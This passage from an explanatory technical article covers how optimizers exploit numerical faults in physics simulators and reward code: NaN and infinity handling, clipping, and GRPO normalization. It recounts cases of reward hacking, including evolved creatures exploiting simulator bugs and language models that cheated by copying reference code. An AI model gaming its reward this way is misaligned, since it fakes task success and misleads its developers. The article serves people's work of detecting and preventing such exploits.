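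MuJoCo computes contact forces by solving an optimization problem, but these forces also grow in proportion to the overlap, according to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025). The paper reports that in such simulators, errors in the gradients (the derivatives that some training methods compute through the simulator) grow with contact stiffness, impact speed and step length. The same three quantities determine how much energy the foot gains. The usual advice is to shorten the step, but the paper finds that sufficiently short steps make the simulation prohibitively slow, so designers keep using steps long enough to cause these problems.

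MuJoCo limits the problem with a safety setting that is on by default, according to MuJoCo's *Types*. The setting keeps a contact's time constant, roughly how long the contact takes to push two bodies apart, at two time steps or more. With a time step of h = 0.01 seconds, it would raise the time constant of the foot's contact from about 0.003 to 0.02 seconds, making the ground much softer. The foot would sink in further, but it would not shoot out.

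Reward code can also miss a brief contact when too much time passes between sensor readings. Robot-learning code often runs several physics steps for each action of the policy and computes the reward only after the last one. *FAQ & Troubleshooting* for mjlab, a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo's GPU version, warns that a collision can begin and end between two readings of the contact sensor. A penalty for the robot hitting its own legs is then never applied. mjlab's solution is to store the sensor's values from every physics step and have the reward code check them all.

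### Creatures that gained free energy

The best-known cases come from artificial evolution. In the early 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, selecting them for how well they swam, walked or jumped. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method. Lehman and colleagues recount that this worked well for typical motion, but fast motion could make errors accumulate. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

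The Euler formula fits this account, because the energy gain rises with the square of the frequency. It also suggests why small parts were useful, since a lighter part on an equally stiff joint oscillates faster. Water resistance can cause a similar error. If drag slows a part at a rate c/m, the drag coefficient divided by the mass, an Euler step multiplies the part's speed by 1 − hc/m. At hc/m = 0.1 the part loses a tenth of its speed, as it should. At hc/m = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, so drag reverses the part's direction and makes it 50 percent faster. Drag grows with surface area and mass with volume, so halving every dimension of a part doubles c/m. Lehman and colleagues do not say which force added energy to the twitching, so either is possible.

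Sims's jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Shorter steps would not necessarily have fixed this ordinary programming bug. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". The simulator Sims eventually published used a Runge-Kutta method that adjusted its step length.

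In a later project, evolution could change the length of the simulator's time steps. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscles. Each robot was scored on how far its centre of mass had moved after ten muscle cycles, regardless of how it got there. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short the steps needed to be for each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps.

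Lehman and colleagues describe robots that evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator use a long time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision, and the corrective force then pushed them up. This added energy that should not have existed, and the robots used it to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the step calculation to reduce penetration.

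In another version of the experiment, Cheney and colleagues multiplied each robot's score by the fraction of cells it left empty, so a robot that filled 400 of 1,000 cells was credited with 60 percent of the distance it travelled. A penalty like this, meant to encourage light bodies, would push evolution towards the same tiny robots as the exploit does.

The motion of these creatures did not depend on an overflow or a NaN, and it would be wrong even if every number in the simulation were finite and accurately rounded. By contrast, the evolved aircraft brake in the same collection got its perfect score from an overflowing force calculation.

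Such exploits still occur. *EC surprising us again*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a student who was evolving virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The graph of the best score looked normal, starting low, then rising and levelling off. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot had exploited a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The case shows that a false score doesn't always look extreme. The post doesn't identify the bug, so it's unclear whether the cause was long time steps, rounding or a coding mistake.

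### What simulators do with an invalid state

When energy keeps growing, the simulation eventually reaches non-finite or extremely large values, and MuJoCo checks for both. At the start of each step, it tests the positions and velocities. It then computes the forces and tests the accelerations before moving the bodies. If a value is NaN or its magnitude exceeds 10¹⁰, MuJoCo issues a warning and resets the simulation. The magnitude test matters because MuJoCo keeps its own denominators at 10⁻¹⁵ or more, so some divisions that would have produced infinity produce huge finite numbers instead.

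The warning usually reads "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC", where QACC is the list of joint accelerations. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to simulators, lists large joint forces, long time steps and severe self-collisions as causes, and suggests shortening a 0.005-second step to 0.002 seconds. By default, MuJoCo prints the warning and writes it to a log file. If a user switches off the automatic reset, the simulation continues with the bad values.

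The limit of 10¹⁰ protects the simulation but is much too loose to protect a reward. An acceleration just below it, lasting one step of 0.01 seconds, gives a robot a speed of 10⁸ metres per second and moves it 1,000 kilometres, and all of these values pass the checks.

MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA graphics processors, runs many simulations in parallel and uses float32 where the original uses float64. Its page in the MuJoCo manual asks users to report any NaNs they encounter. The page also describes "overflow detection", which refers to contact lists running out of memory, not floating-point overflow. In mjlab, which runs on MuJoCo Warp, a NaN in the physics state can reach the policy network and crash the training run.

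mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes two optional tools. One records the last 100 simulation states when a NaN or infinity appears, so that the user can find the cause, and it is off by default. The other ends the episode of any robot whose state has become non-finite, and lets the rest of the training continue. The guide calls this "a band-aid, not a cure", because if NaNs occur whenever a robot grasps an object, the robot never gets the reward for grasping and never learns to do it. Both tools look for NaN and infinity, so a speed of 10²⁰ metres per second passes.

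There is less evidence about PhysX, the engine behind NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. A 2023 log in *Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, shows the warning "Invalid PhysX transform detected" for several parts of a simulated car. A reply explains that the warning appears when the simulation returns NaN values, most likely because of incorrect inputs.

### What a reset does to the reward

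MuJoCo's automatic reset returns the robot to its reference position and sets its velocities and motor commands to zero. Training code that doesn't check for the reset warning treats this jump as the robot's own movement. Suppose the reference position is x = 0, the time step is 0.01 seconds, and an excessive acceleration triggers the reset. The code still has the old position in x_old, so it computes the speed as (0 − x_old) / 0.01.

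| Position before the reset | Computed speed (m/s) | Reward v / E at E = 10 | Reward v / E at E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m ahead of the start | −5,000 | −500 | Minus infinity |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | NaN |
| 50 m behind the start | 5,000 | 500 | Infinity |

The last column shows a realistic case. If the code reads the torques from the simulator's data after the step, instead of using the policy's output, it reads commands that the reset has just set to zero. E is then exactly zero for motors whose torque equals the command.

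A reward that consists only of the computed speed is fairly safe, because its sum over an episode is (x_end − x_start) / dt, whatever happens in between. If a robot walks 50 metres backward, its rewards add up to −5,000, and the reset adds 5,000, which brings the total to zero. Dividing by E breaks this balance. Walking backward at E = 10 gives a total of only −500, but if the torque is 0.1 on the step of the reset, E is 0.01 and that one step adds 500,000. Capping each step's reward also breaks the balance, but in favour of running forward. With a cap of ±10, a robot can run 50 metres forward at 1 metre per second for a total reward of 5,000, and the reset that takes it back to the start subtracts only 10.

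A reset can also come too late to cancel a false reward. An acceleration just below the limit of 10¹⁰ passes the checks and gives the robot a speed of 10⁸ metres per second, which produces a reward of 10⁷ in a single step at E = 10. If a later step triggers a reset, the jump back to the start subtracts that amount, provided E is still 10. But the reward stays in the total if the episode ends before a reset happens.

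The reset also sets the simulation clock to zero. Most training code counts steps, but a loop that runs until the clock reaches ten seconds, like the example in MuJoCo's manual, has another ten seconds to run after every reset. If that loop gives a bonus for each step the robot stays upright, a robot that destabilizes the simulation every nine seconds can collect the bonus indefinitely.

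## When does a bad number win, and when does it only break training?

The effect of a faulty reward depends on what the training code does with it. Code that only compares scores may select the policy with the faulty score. If the code does arithmetic with the scores, a NaN or an infinity usually ruins the neural network, so the designer loses a training run and the policy gains nothing. A very large finite reward is the most dangerous because it can win a comparison and also go through the arithmetic without breaking training.

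### Picking the best score

Suppose a search program tries many policies and stores the best one so far. The programmer might write "replace the stored policy if r > best" or "replace it unless r ≤ best". These tests agree on all ordinary numbers. But every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so "if r > best" rejects a NaN and "unless r ≤ best" accepts it. If the scores 5, NaN, 1 and 2 arrive in that order, the stored best score develops like this:

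| New score | Replace if r > best | Replace unless r ≤ best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| NaN | 5 | NaN |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |

If a program saves each new policy as the best "unless r ≤ best", a policy with a NaN reward replaces one that scored 5, because NaN ≤ 5 is false. Any later score, even 1, then replaces the NaN, because 1 ≤ NaN is also false.

The test `if r > best` fails when the first score is NaN and the program uses it as the starting value of `best`. No later score is greater than NaN, so the program keeps the faulty policy as its best. Python's built-in `max` has the same weakness, so `max(NaN, 1, 2)` returns NaN while `max(1, 2, NaN)` returns 2. If scores come from parallel workers, the result can depend on which worker finishes first. Starting `best` at minus infinity avoids the problem.

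Positive infinity beats every finite score in either version. Under "if r > best", nothing can then replace it, not even another infinity. A program that saves the policy whenever the score improves will save the first policy that scores infinity and never save again.

Filters that select training data have the same weakness. A filter that drops every answer scoring below 0.5 keeps answers that score NaN, while one that keeps only answers scoring at least 0.5 drops them. With the first filter, if no later code uses the score, nothing crashes and the bad examples stay in the data.

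### Sorting and ranking

The documentation of Python's *statistics* module shows that NaNs can put a sort in the wrong order. Sorting 20.7, NaN, 19.2, 18.3, NaN and 14.4 in ascending order gives 20.7, NaN, 14.4, 18.3, 19.2, NaN. An evolutionary program that breeds from the last two entries would choose 19.2 and a NaN, and would discard 20.7, the highest number. The median comes out as 16.35 instead of 18.75, so a program that compares rewards with the group's median would use the wrong baseline.

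Peters (2019), in *NAN handling in the statistics module*, explains that Python's sort uses only "less than" comparisons, and that the result is undefined if those comparisons don't give a consistent order. NaNs therefore don't simply stay where they were while Python sorts the other numbers around them.

NumPy's sort is more predictable and moves NaNs to the end, according to a reader comment under LWN's *Some median Python NaNsense* (2020). Whether a NaN wins therefore depends on how the programmer selects the top scores. Sorting in ascending order and taking the last ten entries selects the NaNs first. Negating the scores, sorting, and taking the first ten leaves the NaNs out, because a negated NaN is still NaN and still sorts to the end.

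NumPy's argmax function, which returns the position of the highest score, picks a NaN if there is one. In an example from NumPy's documentation, it picks the NaN from an array that also holds 4, 2 and 3. The variant nanargmax ignores NaNs and picks the 4. It raises an error if every score is NaN, and according to the documentation, its result can't be trusted if every score is either NaN or minus infinity.

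### Replacing and limiting values

Programmers often clean a reward before using it. By default, NumPy's function nan_to_num replaces NaN with 0 and positive infinity with the largest finite number, which is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in float64. Either replacement can produce a winning score.

Zero is a poor score in a task with positive rewards, but it is the best possible score where all rewards are penalties. Suppose a robot arm loses one point for each centimetre between its hand and the target. A typical step might score −30, and holding the hand exactly on the target scores 0. If the arm moves so violently that its position becomes NaN, the reward becomes NaN too, and nan_to_num replaces it with a perfect 0 unless the programmer has specified another value, such as −1,000.

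Replacing infinity with the largest finite number is worse, because the result passes any later test for non-finite values and still exceeds every correctly computed score. Adding two such rewards overflows to infinity again.

Limiting the reward to a range, say −10 to 10, turns infinity into 10, the best score available. The effect on NaN depends on the code. NumPy's clip and PyTorch's clamp both leave a NaN unchanged. Gimelshein's *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels* changed related PyTorch code so that a NaN in one of the limits also gives NaN, where previously only a NaN in the value did. *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly* corrected PyTorch's clamp on Apple graphics processors, where it had been turning NaNs into ordinary numbers. The clamp function in Triton, a language for writing GPU code, passes NaN on only if the programmer asks for it.

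Hand-written limits are the least predictable. These three Python expressions give the same result for every ordinary number:

| Expression | Result if r is NaN |
|---|---|
| max(−10, min(10, r)) | 10 |
| min(10, max(−10, r)) | −10 |
| min(max(r, −10), 10) | NaN |

In the top row, min starts with 10 and switches to r only if r is less than 10. That comparison is false when r is NaN, so min returns 10, and max then returns 10 because it is greater than −10. The policy therefore gets the maximum allowed reward for a step that has no valid reward.

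### The robot that cannot fall

Walking tasks usually end an episode when the robot falls, and many give a bonus for every step it stays upright. A typical test for a fall is whether the robot's height is below 0.3 metres. If the height is NaN, the test is false and the episode continues.

Suppose the bonus is 1 per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that falls at step 20 collects 20, but one whose physics state becomes NaN at step 20 can collect 1,000, because a NaN state normally stays NaN. The robot gains from this only if the rest of the reward is finite, since a speed of NaN would make the whole reward NaN. If the designer has passed the speed term through nan_to_num, the speed counts as zero and the robot still gets the bonus on every step.

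Reversing the test prevents this. If the code counts the robot as upright only when its height is at least 0.3 metres, a NaN ends the episode at once. The Farama Foundation's Ant task similarly counts the robot as healthy only if all its state values are finite and its height is within a set range.

### How NaN and infinity break a neural network

Most reinforcement learning today is gradient-based: the program computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the score, then adjusts the weights to raise it. For each action, it needs an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

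A single NaN reward spreads through this calculation. It makes the total reward NaN for its own step and for all earlier steps of the episode, because their totals include it. If the program subtracts the batch's average, the average and every advantage in the batch also become NaN. The gradient and then the weights become NaN. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, which become NaN too, so they would keep producing NaNs even if someone restored the weights.

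Some training settings make such NaNs much more frequent, according to Stable-Baselines3. These NaNs soon break the policy, so it gains nothing from the fault.

Infinity usually has the same effect, because later calculations turn it into NaN. Subtracting an infinite average from an infinite reward gives NaN. Many programs also shorten a gradient that is too long by multiplying it by limit / length. If one component is infinite, the length is infinite, so the factor is 0. The finite components then become 0, and the infinite one becomes 0 × infinity, which is NaN.

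A non-finite reward normally helps a gradient-trained policy only if earlier code has converted it to a favorable finite number. Hand-written limits and nan_to_num are suspect because they can do this, and they prevent the crash that would have revealed the fault to the designer.

### Why evolution and best-of-n search keep the faulty candidate

Best-of-n search generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Like evolutionary optimizers that breed from the best policies, it uses the score only to select candidates, not to calculate their weights. A candidate with an infinite score, or with a NaN that the ranking code places at the top, therefore wins without corrupting the network, and the run continues normally.

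Some evolutionary methods do calculate with the scores. They move one central policy towards the random variations that did well, weighting each variation by its score. A single NaN score then makes the central policy's parameters NaN. If the methods weight by rank instead, the NaN doesn't enter the calculation, but the variation that produced it can still be ranked first.

Ranking also ignores the size of a spike. A policy that scores 10⁸ gets the same rank, and so the same weight, as one that beats the runner-up by 0.001. But other policies cannot outrank a score of 10⁸ through real improvement.

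A false high score caused by a one-time fault should disappear when the program tests the policy again. But if the program reuses the winner's old score to save computing time, the false score can stay at the top for the whole run.

### What a finite spike does to a batch

Suppose a gradient-based program collects 1,024 rewards, of which 1,023 are 0.1 and one is 10⁸. It standardizes them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean is about 97,656 and the standard deviation about 3.12 million. The spike becomes

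(10⁸ − 97,656) / 3,120,000 ≈ 32

and each of the others becomes about −0.03.

As in any batch where all rewards but one are equal, the odd one gets √(N − 1) whatever its size, and the others get −1/√(N − 1). A spike of 10 would also become 32. The result changes only when the standardization itself overflows:

| Odd reward out | Its standardized value | The other 1,023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | −0.03 |
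| 10⁸ | 32 | −0.03 |
| 10²⁵, with deviations squared in float32 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinity | NaN | NaN |

When the reward spike is 10²⁵, its squared deviation exceeds the float32 limit, so the standard deviation is infinite and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the batch, but no NaN appears. This starts when the spike reaches about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limits when the other rewards differ, and shows that those differences vanish as the spike grows. In the batch of 1,024, honest rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 would end up only 0.00000003 apart, so the policy learns almost nothing about which honest behaviour is better. Float32 makes this slightly worse because adjacent values near 97,656 are about 0.008 apart, so honest rewards that differ by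 less than that may become identical when the program subtracts the mean.

An advantage of 32 pushes the policy strongly, but one update usually won't change the policy completely. The spike is dangerous if the policy can trigger it again, because more steps in the next batch will then contain it. When k of the N steps in a batch contain the spike, each of those k steps gets an advantage of √((N − k)/k). For N = 1,024, that is about 10 when there are 10 spikes, 3 when there are 100, and 1 when there are 512. The push on each of these actions weakens as spikes become more common, but it stays positive until every step has one.

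A false reward spike does less harm if it comes from noise that the policy can't control. It reinforces whatever action the policy happened to take, and over many batches these random updates mostly cancel. Each spike still overwhelms the correct rewards in its own batch.

### Clipping, normalization and value functions

Clipping each reward to the range −10 to 10 before standardizing doesn't reduce the spike's advantage if the other rewards are all equal. The spike becomes 10 instead of 10⁸, but it still standardizes to 32.

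Clipping helps more when the honest rewards vary. If they average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the clipped spike has an advantage of 31.6, hardly less than before. But an honest reward 0.05 above average now gets an advantage about 0.16 higher than an average one does. Without clipping, the difference would be 0.00000002. Clipping therefore mainly preserves the differences between honest rewards. It reduces the spike's advantage substantially only when the limit is close to the normal spread of the rewards. With an honest standard deviation of 1, the same limit of 10 reduces the spike's advantage to 9.5.

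PPO uses a different kind of clipping, which limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective, typically to the gain from a 20 percent change. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by that much. This slows an exploit, but the next batch starts from the new probability and can raise it again. The protection is also one-sided, as Li and colleagues show for a related algorithm. An action whose probability has already risen past the limit still contributes in full if its advantage is negative, so a large negative spike can cause a large update against that action.

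Some programs divide each reward by a running standard deviation of all rewards. One spike of 10⁸ in a million steps raises that standard deviation to about 100,000, so a correct reward of 0.1 is scaled to 0.000001. Even after ten million steps, it would be scaled to only 0.000003. If the optimizer doesn't compensate for the smaller scale, training remains very slow long after the spike. Once a NaN or an infinity enters a running average, the average never becomes finite again.

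A learned value function, or critic, is a second network that predicts the future reward from each state, and its predictions serve as the baseline for the advantage. Critics usually learn by reducing the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so an error of 10⁸ counts as 10¹⁶ and dominates the update. If a state leads to the spike once in 1,024 visits, an accurate critic predicts about 97,656 for it, and the 1,023 visits with correct rewards all get large negative advantages.

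The critic also spreads the spike's value to earlier states. With a typical discount of 1 percent per step, a state 100 steps before a reliable spike of 10⁸ has a value of about 3.7 × 10⁷. The policy can therefore learn a long sequence of actions that leads to the fault, even though only the last action produces the reward. When the critic correctly predicts a repeatable spike, the spike's advantage falls to about zero and training stops pushing the policy to produce it more often, but by then the behaviour is already established.

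### Tiny differences in GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, can turn even a rounding error into a full-size advantage. The program has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The group's average takes the place of a critic.

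*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, with ε set to zero, when seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, regardless of the size of the difference. The advantages are the same when one answer is correct and the other seven are wrong.

Rounding noise can supply such a difference. A scoring model on a GPU may give the same text slightly different scores in different batches, because the hardware adds the numbers in a different order. Many language models also run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of float32 but only two to three decimal digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart in float32 and 0.0039 apart in bfloat16. If one of eight equal scores is too high by one such gap, its advantage is:

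| Cause of the difference | Difference | Advantage at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Advantage at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One float32 gap | 0.00000006 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| One bfloat16 gap | 0.0039 | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| One right answer, seven wrong | 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

These figures assume that the mean is exact, but rounding it changes the float32 row only slightly. The constant must be much larger than the group's standard deviation to suppress noise. Both values suppress float32 noise, though 10⁻⁶ leaves a hundred times more of it, and neither usefully reduces bfloat16 noise.

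Both values occur in practice. The 2025 code of Hugging Face's TRL library added 10⁻⁴. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as the default of the training framework it uses. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula without a constant. As printed, the formula fails when all scores in a group are equal, so working code needs a constant or a special case.

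*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three methods handle the denominator. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. DAPO's filter misses rounding noise, because a single rounding error gives a group of otherwise equal rewards a tiny but nonzero standard deviation. Dr. GRPO keeps the effect of the noise small, since without the division a difference of 0.0039 gives an advantage of only 0.0034. According to nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a guide to one training library, users can turn off the division by setting norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo to False.

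### Where the division matters

When a checker marks every answer as exactly 0 or 1, rounding adds no noise to the marks, because any floating-point format represents both numbers exactly. A group with equal marks gets advantages of zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that the standard deviation of a group of eight with both marks present lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

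The factor grows with group size. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving out the division can shrink the advantages nearly threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. The division also gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the prompt's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.

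Changing the normalization had little effect in an experiment with maths problems marked right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, using several versions of the normalization. After 80 steps, the average accuracies of four altered versions ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent in its two runs, against 52.6 percent for the standard method. Its average lead of about 1 point was smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs. The paper warns that all versions were still changing at that point. The result provides little evidence about finely graded rewards, where groups can differ by much less than a full point.

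The evidence of harm is much stronger with graded rewards. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where success earned 10 points. A small extra reward for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total. But when every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward supplied much of the remaining variation, and dividing by the standard deviation amplified it. Making the extra reward ten times smaller didn't help. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and final success was 0 or 1 percent at all three sizes Wang tried. The agents had learned to act predictably instead of doing the task. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to its level without the extra reward.

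The maximum advantage in a group of four is 1.5, so advantages of 7 to 9 would be impossible. Wang explains that the software pooled every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the maximum to about 14. The extra reward was a real signal, but the formula would have processed a rounding error in the same way.

Image generators show a similar effect. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring models often give nearly identical scores to images from the same prompt, and that GRPO then produces an "illusory advantage". A trivial difference in score gets as much influence as a real one. Scores kept rising in training while the images became oversaturated under one scoring model and unnaturally dark under another. The paper's derivation says that the gradient grows as 1 / standard deviation, but the advantages never exceed the usual maximum because the score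 differences shrink along with the standard deviation.

Their solution is to have a judge model compare the images in pairs and to use each image's share of wins as its reward. This substantially reduced the problem in their experiments, but how well it works depends on the judge. If the judge must choose between two practically identical images and guesses, the guess also becomes a full-size advantage.

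Small differences do lasting harm mainly when they follow a pattern. Random noise pushes different answers up and down and mostly averages out, though it slows learning. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO the minimum noise in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples that minimum. A consistent error is worse. If rounding favoured longer answers, for example, it would steadily push the model towards writing them.

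*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends filtering out prompts whose results show little variance. This removes the groups that DAPO's test for exactly zero variance lets through, if the threshold is well above the rounding noise.

### Spikes within a group

Large false rewards have the same effect in GRPO as in any standardized batch, but the groups are smaller. Baronio and colleagues trained language models to write fast GPU programs. A correct program earned a reward of 0.3 plus the reference program's running time divided by its own. Their smaller models often cheated, for example by copying the reference program. When all honest attempts failed, the cheating program was probably the only one in its group with a positive reward, and the researchers report that normalization reinforced it disproportionately. The only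 positive reward in a group of 16 gets an advantage of nearly 4, whether the program seems 10 percent faster or a million times faster. Baronio and colleagues responded by starting from a stronger model and giving zero reward to answers that used the reference library's functions.

Replacing the group mean with a less sensitive centre, such as the median, isn't enough to limit the effect of a spike. Li and colleagues prove that as the spike grows, either its advantage grows without limit or the advantages of all the correctly scored answers shrink to zero. Their method therefore also replaces each deviation u from the centre with u / √(1 + (u/κ)²), which leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps every result between −κ and κ. With κ = 1, a deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.0995, and one of 10⁸ becomes 1.

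*STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways to estimate how reliable its reward is, then gives unreliable rewards less influence on the group's baseline and on the update. This should reduce the effect of a numerical fault in only one assessment, but if both use the faulty formula, both may produce the same false score.

Another option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that groups whose rewards barely differ then get tiny advantages. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.4, one bfloat16 rounding error produces an advantage of less than 0.01 instead of 2.47.

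The drawback is that a spike now affects every group in the batch. For example, a batch might have 128 groups of eight answers, with one false reward of 10⁸ among the 1,024. If GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, the answer with the false reward gets an advantage of 2.47, the other seven in its group get −0.35, and the remaining 127 groups train normally. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead gives that answer 28 and the other seven −4, and shrinks the advantages in all the other groups to practically zero.

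## What do the documented cases show?

Few researchers have published accounts of an optimizer exploiting numerical errors, and most are short. The best known concerns an overflow in a simulation of an aircraft brake. Others involve an energy formula that failed when atoms coincided, and a checker that accepted nearly equal distances as equal. The researchers usually noticed the problem because a score was too good or a solution looked absurd.

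### The aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving programs to brake aircraft as they landed. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure on two drums of tape attached to the cable. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues recount that it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

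Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs were producing forces so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes took the result to be zero. Zero force puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so these programs got a perfect score even though they would have torn a real aircraft apart.

Feldt co-wrote this account, so it is first-hand, but it appeared about twenty years after the event. It doesn't include the formula, the number format or how Feldt repaired the simulator. It attributes the zero to numbers too large to store, which "roll over to zero". Some integer overflows do this, but floating-point overflows give infinity under the IEEE 754 default.

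The difference matters because infinity would probably have scored badly. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the scoring in a published version of the experiment. A program had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres, keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, keep the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g and stay within the aircraft's structural limits. Each violation added a penalty, and a perfect program scored zero. An infinite force exceeds every force limit, so it should have earned large penalties.

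Another step must have turned the overflow into something harmless. The table shows what would happen if the code tested each limit with a "greater than" comparison:

| Penalty if | Force is infinite | Force is NaN | Force is read as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable force > 360 kN | Penalty | None | None |
| Deceleration > 2.8 g | Penalty | None | None |
| Stopping distance > 335 m | None | None | Penalty, if nothing else stops the aircraft |

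The error may have occurred in integer arithmetic. A 32-bit integer can hold 2³² different values, and larger results usually wrap around. Multiplying 65,536 by 65,536 gives exactly 2³², which wraps to zero. Most overflowing products wrap to other numbers, but about half of those are negative, and a test for excessive force would not flag a negative force either. This would fit the statement that the simulator only sometimes arrived at zero.

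The fault may also have come from converting a floating-point number to an integer. Java converts NaN to 0 and infinity to the largest integer, while C leaves both results undefined. Feldt's simulator was written in C and later ported to Java. Feldt (2002), *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, describes a further experiment in which a compiler translated the Java code back into C to make it faster. It is unclear from the published accounts which version had the fault in 1997.

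A NaN could also have produced the zero, with no integers involved. Subtracting one infinite force from another gives NaN. If the code then computes the largest force during the landing by starting from zero and updating only when a force is greater, the NaN never replaces the starting value, and the code reports zero as the largest force.

Overflow would have been easy to reach in the 1998 set-up, because some of the programs could use both the exponential function and the aircraft's average speed. The expression exp(v × v) overflows float64 at any speed above about 27 metres per second, and the slowest aircraft in the tests arrived at 30. A limit on the brake pressure would have made the overflow harmless, but the paper doesn't mention one.

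If the simulator had used a force of zero to calculate the aircraft's motion, the aircraft would not have stopped, and under the 1998 rules the program would have got a large penalty for overrunning the tape. So either the zero affected only the measurement of strain, or the 1997 score treated overruns differently.

### What Feldt published at the time

Feldt's 1998 paper and *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, a 1999 paper about the same brake, do not mention an overflow. The 1998 paper refers to a technical report for details, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants*, but the report's abstract does not mention an overflow either. The introduction and conclusions of the 2002 thesis also do not mention one.

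The 1998 paper contains a warning that fits the story. Feldt writes that it is "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors", because every evolved program depends on that environment. The paper proposes evolving many different programs for the same task and letting them vote, so that one program's mistake does no harm. Voting can't help if all the programs exploit the same fault in the simulator.

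More testing wouldn't necessarily have helped. Feldt evolved 80 programs, each in a separate run with 1,000 candidates, 200 generations and 25 test landings per candidate, for a total of about 400 million simulated landings. Feldt then tested the 80 winners on 10,000 landings each, but used the same simulator, and a program that exploits a simulator fault can pass any number of tests that contain the same fault.

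The results suggest that the fault was gone by then. The best of the 80 programs failed 392 of the 10,000 landings, and the average program failed about 1,300. Heavy, fast aircraft were among the hardest cases, whereas the suspicious programs of 1997 had stopped heavy bombers almost perfectly. The thesis concludes that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

None of the 400 programs in the 1999 paper ever exceeded the limit on cable force. Stopping the most energetic aircraft over 275 metres, the target distance in one of the experiments, takes an average force of about 320 kilonewtons. The two sides of the cable share this load, so each carries well under the limit of 360. A force wrongly read as zero would also keep the programs under the limit, but the fault isn't needed to explain the result. Feldt concluded that a weaker and cheaper cable might do, though acting on that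 would be dangerous if the simulator was wrong.

Evolution very likely exploited an overflow in Feldt's simulator, since the mechanism is plausible and Feldt had no obvious reason to invent the story. The details are much less certain, so it is reasonable to cite the case as an overflow exploit, but not as proof that a floating-point infinity produced a high score.

### Carbon atoms on one point

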